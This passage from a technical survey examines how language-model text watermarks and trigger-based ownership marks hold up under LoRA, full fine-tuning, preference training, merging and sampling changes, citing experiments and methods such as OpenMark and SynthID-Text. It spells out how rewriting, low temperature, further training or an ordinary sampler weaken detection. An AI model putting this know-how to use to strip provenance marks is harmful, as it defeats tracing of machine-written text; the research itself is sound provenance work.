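Training on worked solutions can make a model's answers more uniform, which would leave less room for a watermark and could explain part of the drop in detection. Comparing how varied the answers were before and after fine-tuning would help separate this effect from the removal of the watermark itself.

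The drop outside the training subject also shows that other fine-tuning won't always give the near-perfect news scores seen in the other experiments. Those experiments used LoRA with low learning rates, and the Alpaca test ran for very few steps. A user who trains on a narrow task with a higher learning rate or for more steps may lose much of the watermark on all subjects.

### Continued pretraining, instructions and preferences compared

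Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mark Your LLM*, compared several kinds of further training on the same watermarked models. (They are a different group from the Xu and colleagues who trained a detector together with the language model.) They used Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and ran each treatment with both LoRA and full fine-tuning:

- **Continued pretraining** on a million samples from C4, a collection of web pages.
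- **Instruction tuning** on Alpaca for three epochs.
- **Instruction tuning followed by preference training** on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 169,000 human judgements between pairs of answers.

The preference experiments used two training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its scores guide the language model's training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the language model to make each preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

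Xu and colleagues used distillation to embed two inference-time watermarks, KGW (one hashed token, δ = 2) and Aar (two hashed tokens). They also tested ownership marks, which are hidden responses to a secret trigger. In this case, the trigger was "@@@" and the response was "I am llama". They embedded one version of the mark through continued pretraining on web text with the trigger and response inserted, and another through instruction tuning on similarly altered Alpaca data.

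The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. KGW and Aar were both distilled by matching the teacher's probabilities, and the ownership mark is the version added through web text. The KGW and Aar figures are p-values for single texts, which would typically be about 0.5 without a watermark. The ownership mark figures are the share of triggered prompts that produced the hidden response.

| Further training | KGW, full | KGW, LoRA | Aar, full | Aar, LoRA | Ownership mark, full | Ownership mark, LoRA |
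|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Continued pretraining | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 33.5% | 42.5% |
| Instruction tuning | 0.007 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.004 | 0.005 | 75.5% | 78.5% |
| Instructions, then DPO | 0.04 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.06 | 0.003 | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Instructions, then RLHF | 0.02 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 75.5% | 80.5% |

Continued pretraining damaged all three watermarks the most, as in the earlier web-text experiments. Instruction tuning with LoRA left distilled KGW easy to detect, with a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸, while full fine-tuning on the same data raised the p-value to 0.007. For Aar, the p-value after instruction tuning was about the same under both methods.

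The KGW result from Xu and colleagues is compatible with that of Bakshi and colleagues if Xu and colleagues measured their p-values on ordinary prose. After LoRA on Alpaca, Bakshi and colleagues detected distilled KGW in only 9% of instruction answers, but the watermark survived on news text.

Xu and colleagues also report how accurately a p-value threshold of 0.05 separated the model's texts from an equal number of human texts. These accuracies give approximate TPRs. For distilled KGW on Llama 3 8B, the accuracy before further training was 98.5%, so the detector wrongly flagged at most 3% of the human texts. The accuracy of 71.3% after LoRA on web pages therefore implies a TPR of about 43–46%, and the accuracy of 90.8% after LoRA on instructions implies a TPR of about 82–85%.

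Editing the text easily weakened the surviving signal. After LoRA instruction tuning of the distilled KGW version of Llama 3 8B, the p-value rose from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.08 when GPT-3.5 rewrote the model's texts. Rewriting also weakened the signal without fine-tuning, giving a p-value of 0.03.

### Why preference training removed less

In most of these tests, preference training removed little of the watermark that instruction tuning had left. For distilled KGW on Llama 3 8B under LoRA, detector accuracy fell from 90.8% after instruction tuning to 89.7% after DPO and 88.7% after RLHF.

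The training objectives may explain this. Ordinary fine-tuning weakens a watermark by teaching the model to imitate unwatermarked text, whereas DPO raises the probability of one answer relative to another. If neither answer carries the watermark, green tokens should be about equally common in both, so the increases and decreases in their probability should roughly cancel.

In RLHF, the model learns from its own answers, which contain whatever watermark remains. Rewarding helpful content should not particularly favour red tokens. The method also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, which here was a watermarked model.

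In *OpenMarkX*, a platform for testing watermarks, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for the part of this explanation about the source of the text. When they fine-tuned a watermarked Llama 3 8B on unwatermarked text, detection collapsed, but it held up when the training text carried the watermark. A user who fine-tunes a watermarked model on its own answers may therefore preserve the watermark without knowing it is there.

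Preference training can weaken a watermark. Xu and colleagues distilled KGW into Llama 2 7B by training it on watermarked text rather than by matching probabilities. After LoRA instruction tuning, this model's texts had a p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁹. DPO then raised it to 0.03, while RLHF raised it only to 6 × 10⁻⁶. The cancellation in DPO is evidently imperfect, but one result from one model isn't enough to tell how often it fails.

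### Training in one language

Xu and colleagues also made a watermarked multilingual model, then continued its pretraining in one language at a time. The watermark largely disappeared from text in the training language but remained detectable to varying degrees in the others. Training on all the languages removed it more generally but took far more resources.

This extends the pattern seen with news and mathematics to language. A developer checking whether a suspect model descends from its own can use this pattern by choosing which language to test, but it doesn't help someone trying to trace an English text from a model that a user has fine-tuned on English.

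### Identifying a model takes less than identifying a text

The ownership mark's response rate fell from 82.5% to 33.5% during continued pretraining with full fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues still describe the mark as highly robust, because the remaining responses were overwhelming evidence of ownership.

The test sends a suspect model a set of triggered prompts and counts how many produce the hidden response. It then calculates the chance of getting at least that many by accident. The published p-values match a test with 200 prompts and an assumed 1 in 10,000 chance that a prompt produces the response by accident. On those assumptions, even 5 responses out of 200 would have a p-value of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, and the fine-tuned model gave 67.

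The extremely small p-values shouldn't be taken literally, because they depend on an accident rate (how often an unrelated model answers "@@@" with "I am llama") that was assumed rather than measured. But getting that answer 33.5% of the time would be convincing under any reasonable assumption about the accident rate.

Distilled watermarks are also easier to detect when the developer can collect many texts from one model. After continued pretraining with LoRA, a single text from the distilled KGW version of Llama 3 8B had a p-value of 0.04. The test of the whole model, which seems to have used about 4,000 of its texts, had a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁹².

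Under full continued pretraining, the whole-model p-value rose to 1, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the watermark was completely lost. However, their deliberately cautious test requires the detector's accuracy to exceed 55%, five points above chance, and the measured accuracy was 53.4%. With thousands of texts, this accuracy probably reflects a faint trace of the watermark rather than chance, though the trace is far too weak to identify a single text.

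### Why a rare response can outlast a general bias

Part of the ownership mark's advantage comes from where it is active. A text watermark such as KGW biases nearly every sentence the model writes, so almost any ordinary training text counteracts it.

An ownership mark changes the model's behaviour only after the trigger. If "@@@" never appears in the training data, the mark causes no error there, so the gradient doesn't directly push the model to remove it. The mark can still fade as a side effect of learning something else, because training changes weights that the hidden response relies on. Continued pretraining clearly had this effect.

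*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tested a related idea without a trigger phrase. One version of the small model Qwen2.5-3B carried a watermark only in French text, and another carried it in all text. After full fine-tuning on Alpaca, OpenMathInstruct or Dolly (another instruction dataset), the general watermark became much harder to detect than the French one, although the fine-tuning did not target the subject area later used for detection.

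The same reasoning explains this result. English training data corrects an English watermark, and the correction can spread to French through the shared weights. If the model's English is already unwatermarked, there is no correction to spread. The watermark confined to French therefore survives best when users train on other data, and it would have no such protection if they trained on French.

Ownership marks also reduce quality less than distilled KGW does. On Llama 3 8B, Xu and colleagues measured an average accuracy on five benchmarks of 72.9% without any mark, 72.0% with the ownership mark added through web text, and 70.8% with distilled KGW.

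### A mark in the model's reasoning

The triggered response can also be a pattern of reasoning instead of a fixed phrase. In *R-CoT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to add unnecessary checking steps to their written reasoning when a maths question contained a secret trigger, the word "copyright" spelled backwards. They used reinforcement learning to reward these steps on triggered questions while keeping the final answers correct. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it a triggered question with a special system prompt (background instructions) and looks for the extra steps.

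Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the marked models for one round on varying shares of Math10K, a set of maths problems. They do not say whether this training used LoRA or updated all the weights. The TPR is the share of triggered questions that produced the extra steps:

| Share of Math10K used | Llama 3.1 8B: TPR | Llama 3.1 8B: correct answers | Qwen2.5-7B: TPR | Qwen2.5-7B: correct answers |
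|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 87.7% |
| 20% | 98.0% | 79.5% | 98.0% | 84.6% |
| 80% | 95.7% | 70.4% | 98.5% | 86.8% |
| 100% | 97.2% | 64.4% | 98.4% | 85.3% |

The watermark survived fine-tuning on mathematics, the subject the owner uses to check for it. This is a harder test than fine-tuning on an unrelated subject, although the training problems presumably did not contain the trigger. The Llama results are less representative of ordinary use, because accuracy on triggered questions fell by 19 points and few users would keep a model that got that much worse at its task.

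Zhang and colleagues report a false positive rate of zero, meaning that no question without the trigger caused a marked model to add the extra checking steps. An ownership claim also depends on how unmarked models behave. The special system prompt is meant to elicit these steps, so an unrelated model might produce similar ones just by following it. Ruling this out would require testing the same prompt and trigger on a range of unmarked models.

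### What an ownership mark cannot trace

An ownership mark is useful only to someone who can send prompts to the suspect model. The model's operator can interfere by filtering unusual inputs or outputs. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists such filtering and changes to the prompt among the main threats to marks of this kind. Xu and colleagues add that a mark becomes easy to remove once someone knows its trigger. A developer who has to reveal the trigger to prove ownership may therefore be unable to rely on it again.

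The mark doesn't appear in the model's ordinary output, so a teacher with a suspicious essay or a platform with a suspicious post can't detect it in the text. If a chatbot gives the hidden response to the trigger, that is evidence that its model descends from the marked one, but not that the chatbot wrote the essay.

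## Inference-time watermarks under the same fine-tuning

LoRA weakens an embedded watermark by changing the model's effective weights. An inference-time watermark is a rule in the sampling software, which fine-tuning does not change. However, fine-tuning does change the probabilities that the rule works on, which can make the watermark easier or harder to detect.

Gloaguen and colleagues define an inference-time watermark as a function f that takes the model's next-token probabilities, the text so far and a secret key, and returns new probabilities. They define an embedded watermark as a function g that takes the weights and a key, and returns new weights. If fine-tuning changes the weights from θ to θ′, the sampling software still applies f, now to the probabilities from θ′. The developer runs g only once, before releasing the model, so nothing restores the embedded watermark if fine-tuning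 removes it.

The two kinds also differ in whether the training loss includes the watermark. Let z be the original model's logits, d the watermark's shift and r the change from LoRA. With either kind of KGW, the user samples from roughly softmax(z + d + r). If the watermark is embedded, training starts from a model with logits z + d, so d contributes to the prediction error and r tends to point against it. If the sampling software adds d, the loss in ordinary fine-tuning depends only on the model's own logits, and nothing in it pushes r to favour red tokens over green ones. The covariance between d and r, which explained most of LoRA's damage to OpenStamp, should therefore average about zero over many contexts.

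KGW's detector doesn't need updating either, because it doesn't use the model. The same detector can check text from any number of fine-tuned versions.

### Predictable text carries less of the watermark

Fine-tuning often makes a model more certain of its next token, for example by teaching it to answer in a fixed format. KGW then changes fewer of the model's token choices. The table below shows the effect for 200-token texts with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. In the first row, a great many tokens are equally likely. In the other rows, one token has the stated probability at every position, and a great many others share the remaining probability equally.

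| Probability of the top token | Share of green tokens | Average z | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (flat) | 71% | 15.1 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 62% | 12.0 | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 45% | 6.7 | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 31% | 2.1 | 40% |
| 99% | 26% | 0.4 | 3% |

In the 95% row, the top token is red three times out of four. In those cases, the green tokens together start with only 1.25% of the probability, and the watermark raises this to about 9%. When the top token is green, the model would almost certainly have chosen it without the watermark. The overall green share thus rises from 25% to 31%, although the software applies the same δ as in the flat case.

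*CATMark* (2025) gives the same explanation for KGW's failures on predictable text such as code, and measures the model's uncertainty with Shannon entropy, the standard measure. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a different one, spike entropy. For next-token probabilities p_k and a constant m, it is

S(p, m) = Σ_k p_k / (1 + m p_k)

S is close to 1 for a flat distribution and falls to 1/(1 + m) when one token has all the probability. At the settings in the table, m is about 1.85, and the expected share of green tokens is at least 0.71 × S. This lower limit ranges from 25% (the chance level) to 71%.

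An adapter that made every choice 95% certain would thus reduce detection as much as a long run of training does for some embedded watermarks. But longer texts would compensate. At 1,000 tokens, the TPR in the 95% row rises to about 98%. Detection also stops getting worse once the output stops becoming more predictable, and it can improve if the output becomes less predictable. For example, a model fine-tuned to write varied fiction might carry a stronger inference-time watermark than the original.

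A provider can check for this without running a watermark detector. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) uses response entropy, the average of −log P(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. This equals the sum of the average next-token entropies at each position. For each prompt, the paper estimates it from four unwatermarked 100-token responses. If the estimate fell sharply after fine-tuning, the provider could expect weaker detection on those prompts.

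Some methods reduce the problem by ignoring or discounting predictable tokens, and *A Linguistics-Aware LLM Watermarking via Syntactic Predictability* (2025) describes two of them. SWEET watermarks and counts only the positions where entropy exceeds a threshold. EWD gives each token a weight that grows with its entropy. Suppose 180 of a text's 200 tokens came from the 99% case and the other 20 from the flat case. The average z would be about 1.9 if every token were counted, and about 4.8 if only the 20 flat positions were.

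The drawback is that the detector needs the model's probabilities to find those positions. After fine-tuning, it should ideally use the fine-tuned model's probabilities, so a provider with many customers must either guess which model wrote the text or settle for the original model's probabilities.

No detector can recover a watermark from text that the model had no freedom to vary. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) states that an output needs some entropy for a watermark to be both undetectable without the key and robust to editing. Its robustness guarantee therefore covers only outputs that contain a long enough stretch with enough uncertain tokens.

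### When the provider runs the fine-tuned model

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. The customer uploads training data, the provider trains an adapter and keeps it on its own servers, and the customer receives only the model's text. The provider's software picks every token, so it can keep applying the watermark after any amount of fine-tuning. The customer can still weaken the watermark by editing the text or by training the model to give very predictable answers.

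Lowering the temperature concentrates sampling on the likeliest tokens, and *Signature filtering* (2026) notes that concentrating the choice on a few tokens weakens the watermark. A customer who can lower the temperature can therefore weaken the watermark without any training.

Anthropic's Claude watermark shows that this is a practical concern. Raschka's *Claude text watermarking* explains that a secret key and the recent tokens determine pseudorandom scores, which make some candidate tokens more likely to be drawn. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text from several older models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark if the user changes the temperature, top_p or top_k. Top_p and top_k exclude unlikely tokens from the draw. The caveat doesn't apply to newer models such as Opus 5.5.

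A developer can also extend an inference-time watermark to another company's servers if that company runs the required software. In an earlier version of the same page, Anthropic said it would finish adding the watermark by November 10 for some models on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers.

A single key identifies the provider, but not which customer's fine-tuned model wrote a text. Giving each customer a separate key would identify the customer too, but it would require a stricter threshold. With 1,000 keys and a 1% FPR for each, an unwatermarked text would match about 10 keys by chance. Keeping the overall FPR at about 1% would require a per-key FPR of 1 in 100,000, which raises KGW's threshold from about 2.3 to 4.3. Customers whose models write short or predictable texts would be the hardest to identify.

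### When the user runs the model

A developer could release an open-weight model along with watermarking software. LoRA would do no more damage to the watermark than in the hosted case, as long as the user kept using the software. But the user could remove the watermark without any training by switching to an ordinary sampler.

A durability curve would be misleading for inference-time watermarks. After 2,500 LoRA steps, detection could be almost perfect with the watermarking software on and at chance level with it off, and the number of steps would explain neither result. The relevant measure is how many users leave the watermark on.

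Another problem is that the software needs the key to choose the green lists, so a developer who ships a working watermark has to give every user the key. Users could then forge the watermark or check whether their edits had removed it. If users chose their own keys instead, the developer couldn't recognise the text.

An embedded watermark remains when the user changes the sampler, but it weakens with further training. For example, distilled KGW's true positive rate fell from 99% to 52% over 2,500 LoRA steps on web text. An inference-time watermark is therefore the better choice for a model that stays on the provider's servers, because fine-tuning does not damage it. If users can download the model, an embedded watermark is better, since it offers at least some protection against those who only use standard software.

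### SynthID-Text, a deployed example

SynthID-Text is Google DeepMind's inference-time text watermark, which Dathathri and colleagues published in 2024. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) describes it as suitable for production systems such as Gemini.

It chooses each token through a tournament:

1. Draw a set of candidate tokens from the model's probabilities. The same token can appear more than once.
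2. Use the secret key and the recent tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a random score of 0 or 1 for each round.
3. Pair up the candidates. In each pair, the one with the higher score for that round goes through, and ties are settled at random.
4. Repeat with the next round's scores until one candidate is left, and add it to the text.

The detector recomputes the scores and checks whether the text's tokens have more 1s than expected by chance. Unlike KGW, a tournament between pairs leaves each token's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys, though any one key still favours some tokens over others.

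Fine-tuning affects the tournament the same way it affects KGW. If the model has many equally likely tokens, the two candidates in a first-round pair almost always differ, and the winner has a score of 1 about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the model gives one token a probability of 99%, both candidates are that token 98% of the time, so the winner has a score of 1 only about 50.5% of the time. Further rounds add evidence when many tokens are equally likely, but little when one token dominates.

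Google also uses the name SynthID for its watermarks in other media. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) lists images, video, audio and text among the content SynthID covers. However, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) describes the detector that Google released worldwide in October 2026 as a detector for images and videos. Text can therefore carry a watermark while the public has less access to text detection than to image detection.

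### What the before-and-after tests show

No published experiment appears to apply a sampling-based watermark such as KGW or SynthID-Text to the same model before and after a LoRA run. The published decay curves compare embedded watermarks with one another. *MarkTune* compares detection and text quality for both sampling-based and embedded watermarks, but its LoRA tests cover only embedded ones. The contrast between the two families is therefore inferred mainly from how they work.

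The nearest measurements come from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAPITI*, who needed a baseline for an embedded watermark of their own. They applied inference-time KGW and Aar to versions of Llama-2-7B that other people had fine-tuned, and generated 200-token continuations of news articles. They do not describe the fine-tuned models as LoRA models. The figures below are averages over several settings of each watermark:

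| Model | KGW: median p-value | KGW: AUROC | KGW: perplexity | Aar: median p-value | Aar: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.99 | 5.9 | 4 × 10⁻⁸⁸ | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned on maths | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.96 | 4.0 | 6 × 10⁻⁹² | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned to answer questions | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.96 | 3.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁶⁴ | 1.00 |
| Llama 2-Chat | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.92 | 3.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁷ | 1.00 |

Both watermarks were still easy to detect in typical texts from every fine-tuned model. KGW was weaker in the models whose text had lower perplexity, as one would expect if fine-tuning had made their text more predictable. Four models are too few to establish this, and repetition may account for part of the low perplexity. In the maths model's KGW texts, 19% of three-token sequences were repeats, compared with 5% for the starting model.

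Aar's p-values did not follow the same order, but its signal was so strong that its AUROC stayed at 1.00. In the smaller Pythia-1.4B family, KGW's AUROC was 0.98 for the starting model and 0.90 for a chat version, while Aar's again stayed at 1.00.

The table probably overstates how much fine-tuning weakened KGW. Chen and colleagues label the starting model "distilled", their term for models with an embedded watermark. Its p-value of 4 × 10⁻²⁵ is also smaller than any that Gu and colleagues measured for inference-time KGW on Llama 2 7B with comparable settings. The starting model's output may therefore have been watermarked by both its weights and the sampler.

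Other evidence suggests that instruction-tuned models are harder to watermark. *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes* (2024) reports lower output entropy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and describes the model as more challenging for that reason. Of the methods compared on this model, KGW with δ = 2 had the highest detection rate, so a strong enough bias can make up for some of the effect of lower entropy.

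One experiment did use LoRA, but with a watermark that works through the prompt instead of the sampler. In *Watermarking Language Models through Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2024) had one model write hidden instructions for a second model to follow in its answers, such as to include certain uncommon words. They trained a classifier to distinguish these answers from ordinary ones. They then fine-tuned the answering model on Alpaca for one epoch, with LoRA on the attention matrices, and tested whether the classifier still worked.

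Detection accuracy fell in all eight combinations of models that Dasgupta and colleagues tested, by 0.4 to 7.7 percentage points and by 3.8 on average. The largest drop was from 96.5% to 88.8%, which roughly tripled the share of mistakes. Guessing would give about 50%, because half of the answers were watermarked. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the watermark is robust to fine-tuning, but they don't report detection at a fixed FPR, and they fine-tuned for only one epoch on instructions, which is a mild treatment.

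These results can't replace a test of KGW or SynthID-Text. The model itself has to follow the watermarking instruction here, so LoRA can change how well it complies. Fine-tuning can also change the style of both kinds of answer, making a classifier trained on the original model's answers less accurate. A sampler that adds δ to the logits of green tokens, as KGW's does, has neither problem.

Existing durability studies could add a direct test with little extra work. Researchers could fine-tune the original, unwatermarked model on the same data as the versions with embedded watermarks, then sample from it with inference-time KGW. Any fall in detection would show how much harder the fine-tuned model's text is to watermark. If detection of distilled KGW fell much more on the same prompts, most of the extra loss would come from training the watermark out of the weights. This comparison would be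 most useful for mathematics and instruction answers, where a drop in detection caused by more uniform wording could otherwise be mistaken for watermark removal.

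## Attempts to make embedded watermarks last

Researchers have tried to make embedded watermarks more durable by spending longer training them into the model, placing them in different weights and simulating weight changes during training. Several of these methods keep a watermark detectable for longer, but none has stopped detectability from declining as fine-tuning continues. Most tests updated all the model's weights, so they are only indirect evidence about LoRA.

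A method can help by making the watermark stronger at the start or by making it fade more slowly. We can roughly tell these effects apart by converting each TPR into an average detection score, again assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

### Longer training on the watermark

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether training a model on more watermarked text makes its watermark more durable. They made three versions of GPT-2 with distilled KGW, all using one hashed token, γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. The standard version started from an existing GPT-2 and trained on about 40 million tokens, while the long version trained on about 9 billion. A third version also trained on about 9 billion tokens but started from random weights, so it learned language and the watermark together.

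The exact size of the increase is unclear. An appendix describes the standard run as 2,500 steps of about 60,000 tokens each, or about 150 million tokens in total, so the longer runs used between 60 and 225 times as much text.

They then fine-tuned each version and measured detection on 1,000 continuations of news articles. They label LoRA runs elsewhere in the paper but not here, so this was almost certainly full fine-tuning. All three versions started with a TPR of 99–100% at a 1% FPR, and fell to these levels:

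| Version | Web text, 500 steps | Web text, 2,500 steps | Mathematics, 500 steps | Mathematics, 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74% | 47% | 80% | 48% |
| Long | 90% | 63% | 95% | 81% |
| Long, from random weights | 89% | 57% | 98% | 91% |

On web text, the longer training helped mainly in the first 500 steps. It didn't slow the decline between steps 500 and 2,500, when the average score fell by about 24% for the standard version, 26% for the long version and 30% for the version that started from random weights.

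The results for fine-tuning on mathematics are more encouraging. Over the same steps, the average score fell by 28% for the standard version but only 19% and 16% for the other two. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the version trained from random weights kept its watermark on news text because it had never been trained on unwatermarked text before the fine-tuning. An ordinary pretrained model has been trained on a great deal of it, so fine-tuning on mathematics may only need to restore what the model learned then. These figures don't cover the models' answers to maths questions, where the watermarks on Llama-2-7B did worst.

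Gloaguen and colleagues varied the length of distillation and found that the watermark was most durable after 20,000 steps, or about 1.4 billion tokens. Training for longer lowered the true positive rate after fine-tuning by up to 10 points, and the results barely changed beyond 80,000 steps.

Even 1.4 billion tokens is more than eight times what Gu and colleagues used to distil KGW into Llama 2 7B. Starting from random weights would cost a developer much more, because they would have to pretrain a teacher model first and then the student. Gloaguen and colleagues warn that results from a model as small as GPT-2 may not carry over to larger ones.

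Xue and colleagues found that OpenMark, their own watermark, was much easier to detect after fine-tuning when Llama 3 8B had learned it from more tokens. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the TPR at a 5% FPR was 29% for a version that had learned the watermark from 32 million tokens and 72% for one that had used 160 million. But the perplexity of the watermarked text also rose, from 4.0 to 5.3, compared with 3.6 for the original model. The extra training probably made the watermark stronger from the start. Xue and colleagues don't give TPRs for these versions before fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether the watermark also faded more slowly.

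### Avoiding the weights that fine-tuning uses

If fine-tuning removes a watermark mainly through certain weights, a developer could try to embed it in the others. Gloaguen and colleagues tried this with a contrastive variant of distilled KGW:

1. Distil KGW into the original model, which changes its weights from θ₀ to θ₁.
2. Fine-tune that model on OpenWebText until the watermark is gone, which gives θ₂.
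3. Select the weights for which |θ₁ − θ₀| > |θ₂ − θ₀|. Fine-tuning left these closer to their original values than distillation had.
4. Return to the original model and distil KGW again, changing only the selected weights.

The rule excludes weights that fine-tuning left at least as far from their original values as before, on the reasoning that these weights cancelled the watermark. But a weight that moves back towards its original value may also be removing the watermark, so the rule could select some of the weights it is meant to avoid.

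The variant made little difference under LoRA. On Llama-2-7B, its TPR at a 5% FPR was 72% after 500 steps on web text and 56% after 2,500, compared with 76% and 52% for ordinary distilled KGW. With only 100 texts per measurement, these differences could easily be due to chance. Full fine-tuning on web text reduced the TPR of both watermarks to 22%.

After 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics, the variant had a TPR of 69% on news text, compared with 55% for ordinary distilled KGW. This gap is only slightly larger than sampling error would explain. The variant also produced lower-quality text, with a median perplexity of 9.1 instead of 6.6 before any fine-tuning, and it requires three training runs instead of one. Gloaguen and colleagues judged it ineffective overall.

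Xue and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B with 5,000 texts per measurement. After 1,500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics, the TPR was 22% for the variant and 23% for ordinary distilled KGW, so the apparent benefit on mathematics did not recur.

This failure fits the earlier evidence that training can cancel a watermark by changing other weights. LoRA removed most detections of OpenStamp even when the output layer was frozen, so putting a watermark in safer weights offers little protection if changes to the rest of the model can cancel it.

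### OpenMark: training against erasure

OpenMark changes distillation in two ways. First, it lets the watermark adapt to what the model can learn. In ordinary distillation, the student may learn KGW's rule imperfectly, but the detector still tests for the exact rule. OpenMark replaces KGW's hash with a small neural network that takes an embedding of the preceding ten words and gives every token in the vocabulary a score between −1 and 1. The teacher adds δ times these scores to its logits.

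Training adjusts the scoring network and the student together, so that the network learns a pattern the student can reproduce. It also penalises scores that shrink to zero or favour the same tokens in every context. To check a text, the developer runs the scoring network over it and averages the token scores.

The second change is to simulate erasure during training. An inverted teacher applies the scores with the opposite sign, favouring the tokens that the watermark discourages. L_anti is the student's KL divergence from this inverted teacher, so it falls as the watermark weakens. The student's training loss is

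L = L_sim + β [ L_anti(θ) − L_anti(θ − αg) ]

L_sim is the ordinary distillation loss, and g is the gradient of L_anti scaled to length 1. The bracket measures how much a single step of size α in the most damaging direction would weaken the watermark. Penalising it steers training towards weights where such a step does little harm. Xue and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 5.

They also checked whether ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights in this damaging direction. After 300 steps, the cosine of the angle between the weight change and the damaging direction was 0.0048. This is small because most of the change served the new task, but it is about 440 times what a random direction would typically give in a model with 8 billion weights. The measurement supports the theory that training on unmarked text moves the weights in a direction that weakens the watermark.

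### Does OpenMark fade more slowly?

Xue and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked versions of Llama 3 8B on OpenMathInstruct and on OpenCodeInstruct, a collection of programming tasks. They updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. These are the TPRs at a 5% FPR on 200-token continuations of web pages:

| Training data | Watermark | Before | 300 steps | 900 steps | 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
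| Mathematics | Distilled KGW | 96% | 48% | 30% | 23% |
| Mathematics | Contrastive variant | 94% | 45% | 31% | 22% |
| Mathematics | OpenMark | 99% | 70% | 46% | 37% |
| Code | Distilled KGW | 96% | 63% | 32% | 26% |
| Code | Contrastive variant | 94% | 65% | 34% | 30% |
| Code | OpenMark | 99% | 71% | 50% | 39% |

OpenMark was easier to detect than distilled KGW at every step, and its text had a lower perplexity before fine-tuning (4.2, compared with 4.9). But its watermark was also stronger to begin with. After 300 steps on mathematics, OpenMark kept about 58% of its initial average score and distilled KGW kept 45% (all the percentages kept are estimated from the TPRs at a 1% FPR). On code, OpenMark again kept 58%, but distilled KGW kept 63%. After 1,500 steps, OpenMark had kept 37% on both datasets, while distilled KGW had kept 28% on mathematics and 32% on code. So OpenMark seems to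 fade somewhat more slowly over a long run, but not consistently, and much of its lead comes from its stronger start.

The advantage nearly disappeared when the training data was Alpaca. After 1,500 steps, OpenMark's TPR at a 1% FPR was 16.9%. Xue and colleagues describe this as a 16.5% relative improvement over the contrastive variant, which implies that the variant's TPR was about 14.5%.

It's also unclear how much the simulated erasure contributes under fine-tuning, because Xue and colleagues isolated its effect only for merging. Their robustness theorem covers only small weight changes and assumes that the erasure penalty has already reduced the relevant gradient.

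Watermarking an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia B200 GPU took about six hours with either OpenMark or distilled KGW. Each OpenMark training step needs extra passes through the model, but OpenMark reached an AUROC of 0.997 within 2,000 steps, whereas KGW needed 5,000 to reach its maximum of 0.991.

### Merging with unwatermarked weights

People merge models to combine skills or to restore abilities that fine-tuning has damaged. Scharff and colleagues count more than 40,000 publicly shared merged models on Hugging Face. The usual laboratory test merges a watermarked model with its own unwatermarked original. The table combines results from Gloaguen and colleagues for Llama 2 7B with those from Xue and colleagues for Llama 3 8B. The percentages at the top are the original model's share of the merge, and the cells give the TPR at a 5% FPR:

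| Model | Watermark | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Distilled KGW | 98% | 82% | 50% | 17% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Contrastive variant | 98% | 83% | 59% | 34% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B | GaussMark | 97% | 82% | 68% | 33% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | Distilled KGW | 76% | 65% | 30% | 15% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | Contrastive variant | 82% | 62% | 34% | 19% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenMark | 92% | 83% | 57% | 31% | 17% |

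OpenMark's durability is easier to establish under merging than under fine-tuning. In an equal merge, it kept about 47% of its average score, while distilled KGW kept about 35%. OpenMark's two changes to distillation, a learned scoring network and simulated erasure, both seem to help. After an equal merge, the AUROC was 0.79 for an earlier distillation method, 0.82 with the scoring network alone and 0.87 with both changes. But strengthening the simulated erasure by raising its step size α from 0.1 to 5 lowered the AUROC after merging to 0.79 and made the text worse.

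### Merge-Adversarial Training

Scharff and colleagues built merging into distillation directly. Their method, Merge-Adversarial Training, repeats these steps:

1. Choose a random merge weight α.
2. Blend the student with the original model, using weights αθ + (1 − α)θ₀.
3. Compute how far the blended model's probabilities are from those of the KGW-watermarked teacher.
4. Update the student to reduce that distance.

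The original model already serves as the teacher in ordinary distillation, so merging with it adds little overhead. Training has to find weight changes that still produce most of the watermark after the merge shrinks them. This would be impossible if a watermark's strength were proportional to the change in the weights, because halving the change would always halve the watermark.

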